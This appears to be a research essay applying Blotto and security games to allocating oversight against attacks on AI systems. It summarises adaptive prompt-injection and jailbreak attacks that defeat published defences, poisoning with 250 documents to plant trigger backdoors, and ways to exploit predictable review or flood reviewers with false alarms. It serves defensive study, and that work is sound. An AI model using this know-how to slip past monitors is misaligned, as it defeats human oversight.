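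Units of effort are interchangeable in the running example, but a keyword filter for documents may be useless for checking memory. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn extend the weakest-link game to defences that work better against some types of attack than others. They prove an exact result for two attack types and two kinds of defence, one specialised and one flexible.

In the paper's example, the attacker has separate budgets of 3 units for one type of attack and 1 for the other. Suppose these are attacks on documents and on memory, and the overseer has 1 unit of filtering that works only on documents and 4 units of expert time. If the experts review only memory, the overseer holds both channels 15% of the time. If they can also review documents, at 80% of their effectiveness on memory, the overseer does best by spending 55% of their time on documents, which raises the chance to 30%. Experts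 who can move to the weakest channel are especially valuable here because losing one channel means losing everything. For more than two attack types, the paper gives upper and lower limits on the overseer's chance but doesn't prove that they always meet. The limits agreed almost exactly in a numerical test with five types.

### Layers that an attack must all pass

The same theorem favours the overseer when an attack has to pass several checks in a row, because the attacker must win every contest and the overseer needs to win only one. For example, an attack might have to get past a filter on incoming text, a second model that looks for planted instructions, a permission system that restricts which tools the agent can use, and a person who approves payments.

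If the roles are reversed, so that the attacker must breach all n layers, its chance of success is Y/(2nX) whenever its budget Y is less than n times the overseer's budget X. With four layers, an attacker with 100 units has a 100/480 chance, or about 21%, against an overseer with 60. The overseer stops the attack about 79% of the time, compared with 7.5% when it had to hold four separate channels with the same budget.

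| Layers | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 8 | 10% |

The overseer's total effort is the same in every row. With four layers, it picks one at random and puts all its effort there, an amount between 0 and 120 units. The attacker doesn't know which layer this is, so it has to prepare for all of them. It has enough effort to do that properly only some of the time, so it makes no attempt in 58% of periods. In each of the others, it picks a random amount up to 120 units and puts that amount on every layer.

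The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If one cleverly worded passage gets past all four checks, the four layers protect no better than one, and the attacker's chance of success returns to 70%. Checks that rely on the same language model may well share such weaknesses.

### Combining channels and layers

Most real systems have several channels, some with more checks than others. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) solve a game in which the defender must protect every part of a system, and some parts have backups. A part with a single defence adds 1 to the system's exposure, and a part that falls only if the attacker defeats all m of its defences adds 1/m. Their model subtracts each side's effort from its winnings, but the same counting rule works when each side instead has a budget that it must stay within on average. The total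 exposure replaces n in the weakest-link formula.

| Checks on the four channels | Exposure | Overseer's chance of holding everything |
|---|---|---|
| One on each | 4 | 7.5% |
| Five on one channel, one on each of the others | 3.2 | 9.4% |
| Two on each | 2 | 15% |
| Four on each | 1 | 30% |

The second and third rows both add four checks to the original four. Spreading the added checks out helps much more, because a second check on a channel halves its exposure, while a fifth check only reduces it from 1/4 to 1/5. As before, these figures assume that the checks on a channel fail independently and that setting them up takes no extra budget.

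In every equilibrium of Kovenock and Roberson's game, the attacker targets at most one part of the system at a time, and it targets parts with backups less often. If one channel had four checks and the other three had one each, an attacker with 100 units would target the channel with four checks once in 13 attacks.

Other systems survive as long as one route through them stays intact. Paarporn and Marden describe such a network, in which the defender must hold every point along at least one path. Suppose an AI developer keeps three copies of a data set, each of which passes through four separate processing steps, and can tell which copies are untouched. If the developer has 60 units to the attacker's 100, it has a 22.5% chance of keeping at least one copy clean, three times its chance with a single copy. *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* (2015) covers a related case, in which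 the attacker wins by destroying enough points to disconnect a network.

The value of partial success can also depend on which channels the overseer holds. *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden, 2023) analyzes a model in which the defender earns value from the links between points and holds a link only if it holds both ends. A defender that wins two points out of three would score two thirds under the usual rule, but here it scores nothing if no link joins them. An agent that combines a retrieved document with a tool's output has the same weakness, since corrupting either can spoil the answer.

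A system that compares several sources and follows the majority fails only when an attacker corrupts more than half of them. This majority objective is mathematically harder than either of the other two objectives, though it seems like a natural compromise between them. Paarporn and Marden report that researchers have found exact equilibrium strategies for it only with three contests.

### How people attack and defend weak links

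The solutions so far assume that the side with more effort on a front always wins it. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study the weakest-link problem when each side's probability of winning a front equals its share of the total effort there. The attacker then does best by attacking every front, because the first units of effort on each bring the largest gains. Even if the defender values success five times as much as the attacker does, six fronts are enough to reduce its expected gain, net of effort, to zero. With more than six, the defender sometimes makes no effort on any front.

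Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University. In each round, a defender and an attacker divided tokens among four boxes. The defender earned 200 tokens for holding all four, and the attacker earned a prize for taking at least one. The prize was 40 tokens in half the rounds and 80 in the rest. Both sides paid for every token they used, whether they won or lost. Players met a new opponent each round and switched roles halfway through each set of 20 rounds.

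When the higher allocation always won a box, the students played much as the theory predicts.

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Prize of 40** | | |
| Attacker targets at most one box | 100% | 89% |
| Defender covers all four boxes | 100% | 87% |
| Attacker wins | 40% | 33% |
| **Prize of 80** | | |
| Attacker targets at most one box | 100% | 81% |
| Defender covers all four boxes | 62.5% | 62% |
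| Defender covers none | 37.5% | 30% |
| Attacker wins | 69% | 68% |

Most strikingly, when the prize was larger, defenders facing a stronger attacker usually protected either every box or none, and only 8% of their allocations covered one, two or three boxes. Both sides tended to spend more than predicted, as people usually do in such experiments.

In theory, attackers under Clark and Konrad's rule should have attacked all four boxes, but they did so in only 24% of rounds with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger one. In more than half of the rounds, they targeted one box or none. The researchers suggest that people who need only one success naturally concentrate on one target. It is less clear whether this lowered their earnings. When very heavy spenders are excluded, attackers who attacked all four boxes earned more on average than those who attacked one (6.7 tokens against 3.8 with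 the smaller prize, and 29.5 against 23.4 with the larger). When they are included, the difference almost disappears.

If real attackers behave like these students, an overseer should expect concentrated attacks even where spreading out would work better. The overseer should also be careful about what it concludes from a channel where it sees no attacks. In the running example's equilibrium, each channel goes unattacked on three days out of four, although the attacker attacks every day and succeeds on most days.

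## When the attacker can see or learn the defence

The solutions so far assume that both sides choose at the same time, but an attacker can often learn something about the defence before acting. Developers publish descriptions of their safeguards, employees talk, and anyone with an account can send inputs to a system and watch how it responds. The harm to the overseer depends on what the attacker learns:

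- the probabilities of review, for example that the overseer checks documents on three days out of four
- today's allocation, for example that the overseer is checking memory and nothing else
- the behaviour of a fixed defence, for example that a filter lets a certain kind of wording through

In a zero-sum game, an overseer who randomises optimally could publish the probability of each allocation without helping the attacker, but the allocation chosen for the day has to stay secret. The behaviour of a fixed defence is the hardest to hide, because an attacker can keep testing it.

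### Why the overseer can publish its probabilities

Suppose the overseer announces a mixed strategy s. The attacker replies with whichever strategy t leaves the overseer the smallest expected share, U(s, t). The overseer should therefore announce the s for which this smallest share is as large as possible, and it receives

max over s of [min over t of U(s, t)].

If the attacker had to announce its plan instead, the overseer would receive

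min over t of [max over s of U(s, t)].

When neither side announces a plan, each can still use the one it would have announced, so the overseer's equilibrium share is at least the first figure and at most the second. The two figures are equal by the minimax theorem, so the overseer loses nothing by announcing s.

The proof doesn't cover an attacker who sees today's allocation. That attacker can reply to that one allocation, so the overseer can secure only what its best fixed allocation would earn. A fixed allocation is a mixed strategy with all its probability on one choice, so it can't do better than the best mixed strategy and usually does worse. With 60 units against 100, the overseer still holds 30% after publishing its probabilities, but holds nothing if the attacker sees each day's allocation in time to respond.

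In the earlier game with two channels, the overseer loses an average of 0.75 a day by choosing at random which channel to check under the original plan. If the attacker knows which channel the overseer is checking today, he attacks the other one, and the average loss doubles to 1.5. The overseer would then do better by checking documents every day, which reduces the loss to 1.

An overseer can therefore explain its method in public, provided it keeps each random draw secret until the review is over. Revealing old draws does no harm if each new one is independent of them. The current draw can still leak, for example through a staff rota or a delay that occurs only when a person is reading the agent's requests. An attacker might then learn that someone is reviewing a channel, but not which one. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) covers such cases by grouping the choices that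 an observer cannot tell apart, and defines solutions that lie between full secrecy and full commitment.

### The cost of committing effort in public

Some defences cannot change from day to day. *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of antivirus software, which attackers usually know well, and contrasts it with intrusion detection that defenders move around. In the paper's model, the overseer first places some of its effort where the attacker can see it. The overseer then divides the rest, and the attacker divides its own effort, secretly and at random. Each side has to stay within its budget only on average. The overseer's public and hidden effort on the same channel add up.

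The overseer should divide its public effort in proportion to the channels' values. If it publicly commits all of its 100 units to four equal channels, each gets 25. An attacker with 60 units can take a channel with slightly more than 25 units, so he takes about 2.4 channels on average, and the overseer holds 40% of the total value. The overseer would hold 70% if it allocated the same 100 units at random. If the overseer has 60 units and the attacker has 100, the overseer holds nothing when all its effort is public. The same is true of any fixed split that the attacker can predict.

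The table applies the formula to budgets that are partly public.

| Share of the overseer's budget that is public | Overseer 100, attacker 60 | Overseer 60, attacker 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 25% | 69.5% | 26.5% |
| 50% | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 75% | 63.9% | 13.6% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 0.0% |

The stronger overseer loses little as long as it keeps a quarter of its effort hidden, because the attacker still has to guess where that quarter will go, but the weaker overseer does worse as soon as any of its effort is revealed.

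Paarporn and colleagues also compare entirely public budgets with entirely hidden ones, and prove that a public budget must always be at least twice as large as a hidden one to do equally well. An overseer with 100 hidden units facing an attacker with 60 would need 200 public units to do as well, and one with 60 hidden units facing an attacker with 100 would need about 143. The ratio of public to hidden units grows without limit as the overseer's hidden budget shrinks.

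### Security games

In a security game, the attacker chooses a single target after learning the probabilities of inspection. Suppose the four channels have the values used earlier (4 for training data, 3 for retrieved documents, 2 for tool outputs and 1 for memory) and the overseer can do an average of 1.5 full reviews a day. A full review always stops an attack on the channel it covers. If the overseer reviews a channel of value v with probability p, it loses an average of v(1 − p) when that channel is attacked.

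To keep this loss down to some level L, the overseer has to review the channel with probability 1 − L/v. For the three most valuable channels, this takes a total of 3 − L(1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2) reviews a day. Setting that total to 1.5 gives L = 18/13, or about 1.38. Memory needs no review, because even an attack that is certain to succeed there causes a loss of only 1.

| Channel | Best probability | Loss if attacked | Probability in proportion to value | Loss if attacked |
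|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 65% | 1.38 | 60% | 1.60 |
| Retrieved documents | 54% | 1.38 | 45% | 1.65 |
| Tool outputs | 31% | 1.38 | 30% | 1.40 |
| Memory | 0% | 1.00 | 15% | 0.85 |

An attacker who knows the probabilities picks the channel with the largest loss. That loss is 1.38 under the best plan and 1.65 under the proportional plan, which gives memory some of the effort that would be better used on documents and training data.

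No other plan can do better. Suppose the attacker targets training data with probability 3/13, documents with probability 4/13 and tool outputs with probability 6/13. With no defence, the average loss would be 36/13. A full review of any one channel reduces this loss by 12/13, so 1.5 reviews leave an average loss of 18/13, however the overseer divides them among the channels.

The overseer could follow its plan by drawing each day's schedule at random, with one review on half of the days and two on the other half. Out of every 26 days, on average, it would review training data and tool outputs on 8, training data and documents on 5, training data alone on 4, and documents alone on 9. If the attacker could read the schedule each morning, the average loss would rise from 1.38 to 3.15.

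In the Colonel Blotto game with the same values, the overseer gave memory a tenth of its effort. The attacker could divide his budget, so he could take an unguarded memory channel with almost none of it while attacking the other three. In a security game he has only one attack, and using it on memory means giving up an expected gain of 1.38 from another channel. If the overseer could carry out more than about 1.92 reviews a day, it would need to review memory too, because the other channels would then be so well guarded that memory became the best target. An overseer that faces many attackers at once, or a single attacker who can attack several channels together, should not rely on the result that memory needs no review.

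The solution also assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the overseer loses. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that this is untrue of the security games used in practice. When the assumption fails, announcing a plan can be an advantage. In one of their examples, a player who moves at the same time as the opponent earns 1, but earns 2.5 by publicly committing to choose by a fair coin toss, because the announcement changes the opponent's best reply.

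An overseer that doesn't know whether the attacker can see its plan could be unsure which plan to use. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, the best plan to announce is also an equilibrium plan when the attacker can't see the defence. This holds when a unit of defence that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. In simulated games that broke this condition, exceptions were very rare. They were much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once, as someone who plants instructions in web pages and tool outputs can.

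### Airports, flights and ports

Several US agencies have used security games to schedule patrols. According to An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a system called ARMOR in August 2007 to choose which entrance roads get checkpoints and which of the eight terminals get dog patrols. In October 2009 the Federal Air Marshal Service began assigning marshals to international flights with a related system, IRIS. The calculation was harder because marshals have to fly tours that return them to where they started. The Coast Guard uses a third system, PROTECT, for boat patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

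The Coast Guard compared its patrols in Boston before and after it introduced PROTECT. The earlier schedules had a weekly pattern, with many patrols on one day and few on another, and crews did not consistently visit the most valuable areas most often. Both problems disappeared after the change. The Coast Guard had added no boats or staff, but a team playing terrorists judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent, and crews began to report illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before.

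These results show that the software made patrols less predictable. They are weaker evidence that it made the port safer, because crews received better patrol guidance at the same time and there was no comparison port. Attacks on ports are so rare that nobody could count how many the patrols prevented. Kim and colleagues cite two cost-benefit studies for the claim that security games have saved the US government over $100 million.

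PROTECT also departs from the theory by modelling attackers who are more likely to choose better targets but don't always choose the best one. In simulations of the port, across the range of attacker behaviour its designers thought plausible, this plan did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

An and Tambe distinguish protecting airports and ports from protecting wildlife. Terrorists watch a target for a long time, and a single attack ends the game. Poachers attack repeatedly with less planning, so rangers can use records of past attacks to revise their patrols, perhaps every month. Most people who plant instructions in web pages probably resemble poachers. Someone who poisons training data to create a lasting backdoor is more like a terrorist, and the overseer may not get to learn from one attack and try again.

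### The proposal to use security games for AI

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues used a conference track for speculative ideas to present their proposal for applying security games to AI. The proposal discusses three uses and reports no experiments.

One is auditing the human feedback that developers use in training. The developer commits in advance to a random policy for rechecking preference data, and an attacker chooses which data to corrupt. The developer might compare answers across annotators, relabel suspicious examples, or inspect those that most influence the model. Kim and colleagues accept that no attacker would see the whole policy, although annotators can partly learn whose work gets rechecked. They regard full knowledge as a cautious assumption, because a policy that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less.

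Another use is evaluation before release. A developer has a limited number of reviewers, both experts and weaker language models, to divide among fields such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be more frequent and medical errors more harmful. The developer would use the game to decide how much attention each field gets, and the reviewers would then look for weaknesses in their usual ways.

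The third use is deployment, where a company that runs several models of different cost and reliability has to decide which model handles which task, knowing that an attacker will look for sensitive tasks assigned to weak models. In this use and in evaluation, the opponent can also represent ordinary failures. This is questionable because the best defence against chance differs from the best defence against an opponent, as Golany and colleagues found.

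The proposal lists several obstacles to using it. For auditing, a developer would need to know how much harm each corrupted example causes, even though the data are noisy and annotators may collude. For evaluation, the developer would need values that reflect rare disasters as well as average errors, a common way to describe reviewers who make different kinds of mistakes, and a model of attackers built from few recorded attacks. Many tasks also combine several steps, so they do not divide neatly into separate targets. For deployment, the company would have to learn each model's weaknesses while using it on a changing range of tasks.

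Planning with the wrong values can increase the expected loss. In the worked example, if manipulated training data would do 6 units of harm but the overseer plans for 4, an attacker who knows the true figure can cause an expected loss of 2.08. A plan based on the correct value would have limited it to 1.50. The airport police faced the same difficulty, but with eight terminals that hardly changed from year to year.

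### Attackers that study a fixed defence

In security games, a review either happens or doesn't. Many defences of AI systems run all the time, but an attacker can still beat them by finding an input they fail to stop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested such defences against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

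The researchers chose twelve published defences. They tested ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model. For each defence, they picked the automated attack method they thought most likely to succeed. Each method repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the results and revises the most promising ones. In most of the tests, a language model wrote the new attempts. The success rates below are the shares of test cases in which the automated attack worked.

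| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions emphasise the user's real request or forbid harmful answers | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Developers train the model further on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% for all three |
| Filters | A separate model labels content as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Secret tests | The defence checks for manipulation with a prompt or key that the attacker doesn't know | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

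Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. One of the trained defences let through 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. The attacks in a standard set are written before their writers see the defence, so the set tests the defence against an attacker who moves first.

The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections one at a time and watched what the agent did. They beat all 40 challenges. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. The 100% figure combines the results of hundreds of people with many attempts each, and a single attacker would do less well.

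The attackers also had the advantage of large amounts of computing power and an automated search with access to the filter's confidence score for each decision. Someone who hides text in a web page may never find out whether an agent read it, but can often test the attack first by opening an account with the same product. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so its exact rates may not apply to current systems. Nasr and colleagues still see a use for filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

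Developers have also relied on fixed sets of attacks. Nasr and colleagues list the tests in xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4 among the evaluations that reused known attacks. They recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. They also warn that failing to break a defence, even with an adaptive test, does not prove it secure.

Earlier work on image recognition suggests that better training would require generating new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training. Image models trained this way became more robust, though only against the kinds of attack developers had generated. Training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection.

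### Can a trained defence be random?

Unlike a random review schedule, a trained filter keeps the same weaknesses until someone replaces it, so an attack that gets past it once will usually get past it again.

Keeping part of the defence secret helps only a little. MELON, one of the two secret tests in the study by Nasr and colleagues, runs the agent twice, the second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON flags it as following instructions in something it read. The automated attack succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON's design and in 95% with full details. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

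An overseer could try to create real randomness by training several filters and choosing one at random for each input. If there are two filters and each catches every attack that fools the other, a random choice stops half of those attacks on average, while running both stops them all. If an attack fools both filters, neither arrangement stops it. Choosing at random therefore never catches more attacks than running every filter, but it takes less computation and raises fewer false alarms. An attacker who can test repeatedly can also look for wording that succeeds against most of the filters. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

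Randomising makes more sense for checks that are too expensive to run on everything, such as expert review or a slow second model. An attacker can't learn which pages an expert will read tomorrow by testing the product. The overseer can also make its fixed defences harder to learn by limiting how often an account can test them and how much the responses reveal. In the study, the automated attack on the other secret test did badly at first but improved sharply after a few rounds of feedback.

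Fixed filters are still much cheaper than experts, and the model of public and hidden effort shows how to combine the two. Suppose a unit of public effort costs half as much as a hidden one. An overseer with money for 60 hidden units, facing an attacker with 100, does best to buy 80 public units and 20 hidden ones, which raises its share from 30% to 37.5%. It should buy no public units if they cost more than 60% as much as hidden ones, and it should always buy some hidden units. But this calculation assumes that the filters provide 80 units of protection against every attack. If the attacker has found wording that passes all of them, only the 20 hidden units still protect the system, and the overseer's share falls to at most 10%.

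## How review effort turns into detection

In the games so far, the side that puts more effort into a channel always wins it, however small its lead. Review is less certain. A careful reader can overlook a planted instruction, and a crude attack can succeed because nobody checked the page it was on. When extra effort only improves the odds, the overseer should divide its budget differently, and it may not need to randomise at all.

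### The ratio rule

The most widely studied alternative makes each side's chance of winning a channel equal to its share of the effort there. If the overseer spends x and the attacker spends y, the overseer holds the channel with probability

x/(x + y).

Economists call this the Tullock rule. Paarporn and Marden trace it to research on rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win favours rather than to produce anything. Clark and Konrad's weakest-link model uses the same rule.

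Lawrence Friedman solved the matching Blotto game for two players in 1958, in a study of advertising budgets. *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2015) extends his result to any number of players. In the two-player game's only equilibrium, each side divides its budget in proportion to the channels' values, without randomising, and the overseer's share of the total value is X/(X + Y). In the running example this is 60/160, or 37.5%.

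When the four channels are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, the overseer puts 24, 18, 12 and 6 units on them, and the attacker puts 40, 30, 20 and 10. These equal the average efforts in the General Lotto solution, but both sides now spend these amounts every day.

| Overseer's budget (attacker has 100) | Share if more effort always wins | Share under the ratio rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 16.7% |
| 60 | 30% | 37.5% |
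| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 75% | 66.7% |
| 500 | 90% | 83.3% |
| 900 | 94.4% | 90% |

The ratio rule helps the weaker side and hurts the stronger one. Hard limits on the budget make no difference, because the best plan spends the same amount each day. The number of attackers doesn't matter as long as they value the channels alike. A thousand uncoordinated attackers with 100 units between them leave the overseer with the same 37.5% as a single attacker with 100 units. But the overseer does badly under this rule when one breach is enough for the attacker to win. If both sides split their budgets evenly over four channels, the overseer holds all four only 2% of the time, compared with 7.5% in the earlier weakest-link game.

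### Why surprise stops paying

Suppose the attacker puts 25 units of effort into a channel every day. An overseer that puts in 15 units every day holds the channel 15/40 of the time, or 37.5%. An overseer that alternates between 0 and 30 units uses the same effort on average but holds the channel only 27.3% of the time, the average of 0% and 54.5% (30/55). If more effort always won, alternating would be better, because it would hold the channel every second day, while 15 units would always lose to 25.

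The difference comes from diminishing returns. Against 25 units, the overseer's first unit adds 3.8 percentage points to its chance of detection, the sixteenth adds 1.5 and the thirty-first adds 0.8. Moving effort from a lightly reviewed day to a heavily reviewed one therefore loses more detection than it gains. When the side with more effort always wins, one unit decides the result and most others add nothing, so a player does better by keeping its allocation unpredictable.

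The overseer also loses nothing if the attacker can see its allocation. An attacker who knows that the overseer has put 15 units on each of four equal channels can still do no better than put 25 on each. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) proves that moving first in full view gives the same result as moving simultaneously whenever the ratio between the two sides' values is the same on every channel. When the ratio varies, moving first can help. In one of the paper's examples, a player with half the opponent's budget cares mainly about a channel that the opponent values little. Moving first raises this player's payoff from 2.16 to 2.46 out of a possible 6.

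These results depend on how much an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning a contest. A more general rule raises both efforts to a power r, and the overseer wins with probability x^r/(x^r + y^r). At r = 1 this is the ratio rule, and as r grows it approaches the original rule that more effort always wins. According to *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game*, an equilibrium in which neither side randomises always exists when r is at most 1 on every channel, but can fail to exist even if r is above 1 on only one channel.

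In the running example with r = 2, an overseer that splits its effort evenly holds 1.06 channels on average against an attacker who does the same. Against that attacker, it would hold 1.18 if it abandoned two channels and put 30 units on each of the others. But an attacker who expected this would move his effort too, so the overseer would again benefit from being unpredictable.

### Which rule fits review

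The ratio rule fits some kinds of testing well. Suppose a channel has one weakness and both sides are searching for it. If each side's chance of finding it in the next minute is proportional to its effort, the overseer finds it first with probability x/(x + y). The overseer then has to repair the weakness before the attacker finds it. If the channel has three weaknesses and the attacker needs only one, the overseer has to find all three first. With 15 units of effort against the attacker's 25 on each weakness, its chance of doing so is about 5%, compared with 37.5% for a single weakness.

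An hour of review may also be worth more or less than an hour of attack. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019) mentions work by Robson that multiplies one side's effort by a constant to represent an advantage. Nobody has measured this constant for AI systems, but if an hour of review were worth two hours of attack, the overseer's 60 units would count as 120 and its share would rise to 54.5%. If it were worth half an hour, the share would fall to 23.1%.

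A fixed filter is closer to the original rule, since an attacker who has found wording that gets past it will usually succeed again. Expert review fits neither rule exactly, because the result depends on how much harmless material the experts have to read.

### When most alerts are false

A filter's hit rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose 100,000 documents reach an AI system each day and 10 of them contain attacks. A filter with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 9 attacks and about 1,000 harmless documents. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents contains an attack, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all documents correctly.

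| Attacks per 100,000 documents | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 350 | 315 | 997 | 24% |

The first row is roughly the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on the public web. The last row matches breast cancer screening in North America, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four cancers for every 1,000 women. Attacks on AI systems may be hundreds of times rarer than that, even though cancer screening is a well-known example of searching for something rare.

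An expert who spends a minute on each alert can read 480 in an eight-hour day, or about 48% of them. If the expert recognises 90% of the attacks among those alerts, the chance of catching any one attack is 90% × 48% × 90%, or about 39%.

| Change | Chance of catching an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Raise the filter's hit rate to 99% | 42% |
| Add a second expert | 77% |
| Add a second and a third expert | 81% |
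| Cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% | 81% |

Here each extra hour of expert time adds the same benefit until someone has read every alert, after which more time adds nothing. Reducing false alarms helps as much as adding two experts, because it leaves 109 alerts, which one person can read in under two hours.

The attacker can also add false alarms. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* describes attacks that flood a network's defenders with harmless signals to wear down their attention. Another thousand false alerts would cut a single expert's coverage to about a quarter and the chance of catching an attack to 19%.

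Replacing the filter with a language model may not reduce false alarms. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a study of whether models can tell if code meets its requirements, more elaborate instructions can make a model more likely to criticise correct code.

### How people miss rare attacks

The calculation assumed that experts recognise 90% of the attacks they read, but people do worse when there is rarely anything to find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. When targets become rarer and nothing else changes, miss rates in these experiments rise from 10% to 30–40% or more. People can still tell targets from harmless items about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before reporting a target.

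*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The rarity of targets also affects trained professionals. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

In the example, under 1% of the alerts are genuine. If experts missed 40% of the attacks they read instead of 10%, the chance of catching an attack would fall from 39% to 26%. Good protection on a channel could make misses more common, because attackers who go elsewhere leave its reviewers with even fewer attacks to find.

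*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many remedies that failed to remove the effect, including recording searchers on video, making them wait before answering, and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Becker and colleagues tested a more promising method on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. One tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added displays with known Ts and told the students afterwards where each one was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

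An overseer could likewise plant known attacks among the items its experts read. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind was planted. Planting familiar attacks may therefore do little to help experts spot an unfamiliar one. The evidence comes from images, and nobody has shown that people looking for injections in text behave the same way.

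Attention also declines over time. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* cites evidence that a trained and motivated analyst's ability to spot threats can begin to fall in under 20 minutes. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* reports that the decline is greater when events arrive faster. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most missed rare targets to lapses of attention.

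These findings may exaggerate the problem for office work, since *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* points out that many laboratory tasks are boring and undemanding. If the findings do apply to office work, an expert's eighth hour of reading would catch less than the first. The rare, thorough audits that suit the weakest-link game would then need more reviewers, because longer shifts would add little.

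### Cheap repetition

An attacker who fails can often try again with almost no effort. If an attack works 0.5% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. After 500 tries it is 92%. If an overseer halves the success rate to 0.25%, the chance over 100 tries falls to 22%, but the attacker can bring it back to 39% by trying 200 times. The extra tries take little effort if a program writes them.

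Real tries are not independent, and the same 0.5% success rate can arise in different ways. A language model's answers usually vary somewhat at random, so every scenario might have a 0.5% chance of failing on each try. Or one scenario in 200 might always fail while the others never do. In that case, repeating the same attack on a single scenario leaves the chance of at least one success at 0.5%. If half the scenarios are immune and the rest fail 1% of the time, 100 tries on one scenario have a 32% chance of at least one success. With a fixed attack, differences between scenarios always make at least one success less likely than it would be if tries were independent.

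An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, as participants in the contest held by Nasr and colleagues did, so later attempts may succeed far more often than the first. Limiting how often each account can test the system helps less against an attacker who spreads attempts across many accounts.

Shared weaknesses also affect how much damage a successful attack does. Suppose someone sends an attack with a 0.5% success rate to 1,000 agents that run on the same model. On average, 5 agents fail, whether they fail independently or all together. If the failures are independent, at least one agent almost certainly fails, but rarely more than a dozen do. If the agents all fail together, there is a 99.5% chance that none fail and a 0.5% chance that all 1,000 do. An overseer whose total loss is the sum of the losses from each failed agent has the same expected loss either way,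 but an overseer that cannot survive a single breach is safer when the agents fail together.

To find out which situation it faces, an overseer has to run the same attack many times on each scenario and report the results for each scenario separately. The average success rate over all attempts doesn't show the difference.

### Poisoned documents in a growing training set

Data poisoning is a contest in which the attacker's effort may hardly depend on how much data the overseer has to protect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is the largest test of this so far, and it found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of very different sizes. The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes. They trained 36 of them on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, and the other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, on either half or double that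 amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In smaller experiments, the researchers trained an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

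A reviewer who reads documents at random has to read more of them when the model is larger. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the reviewer would have to read about 29,000 documents, on average, to find one poisoned document in the smallest model's data, and about 620,000 in the largest model's.

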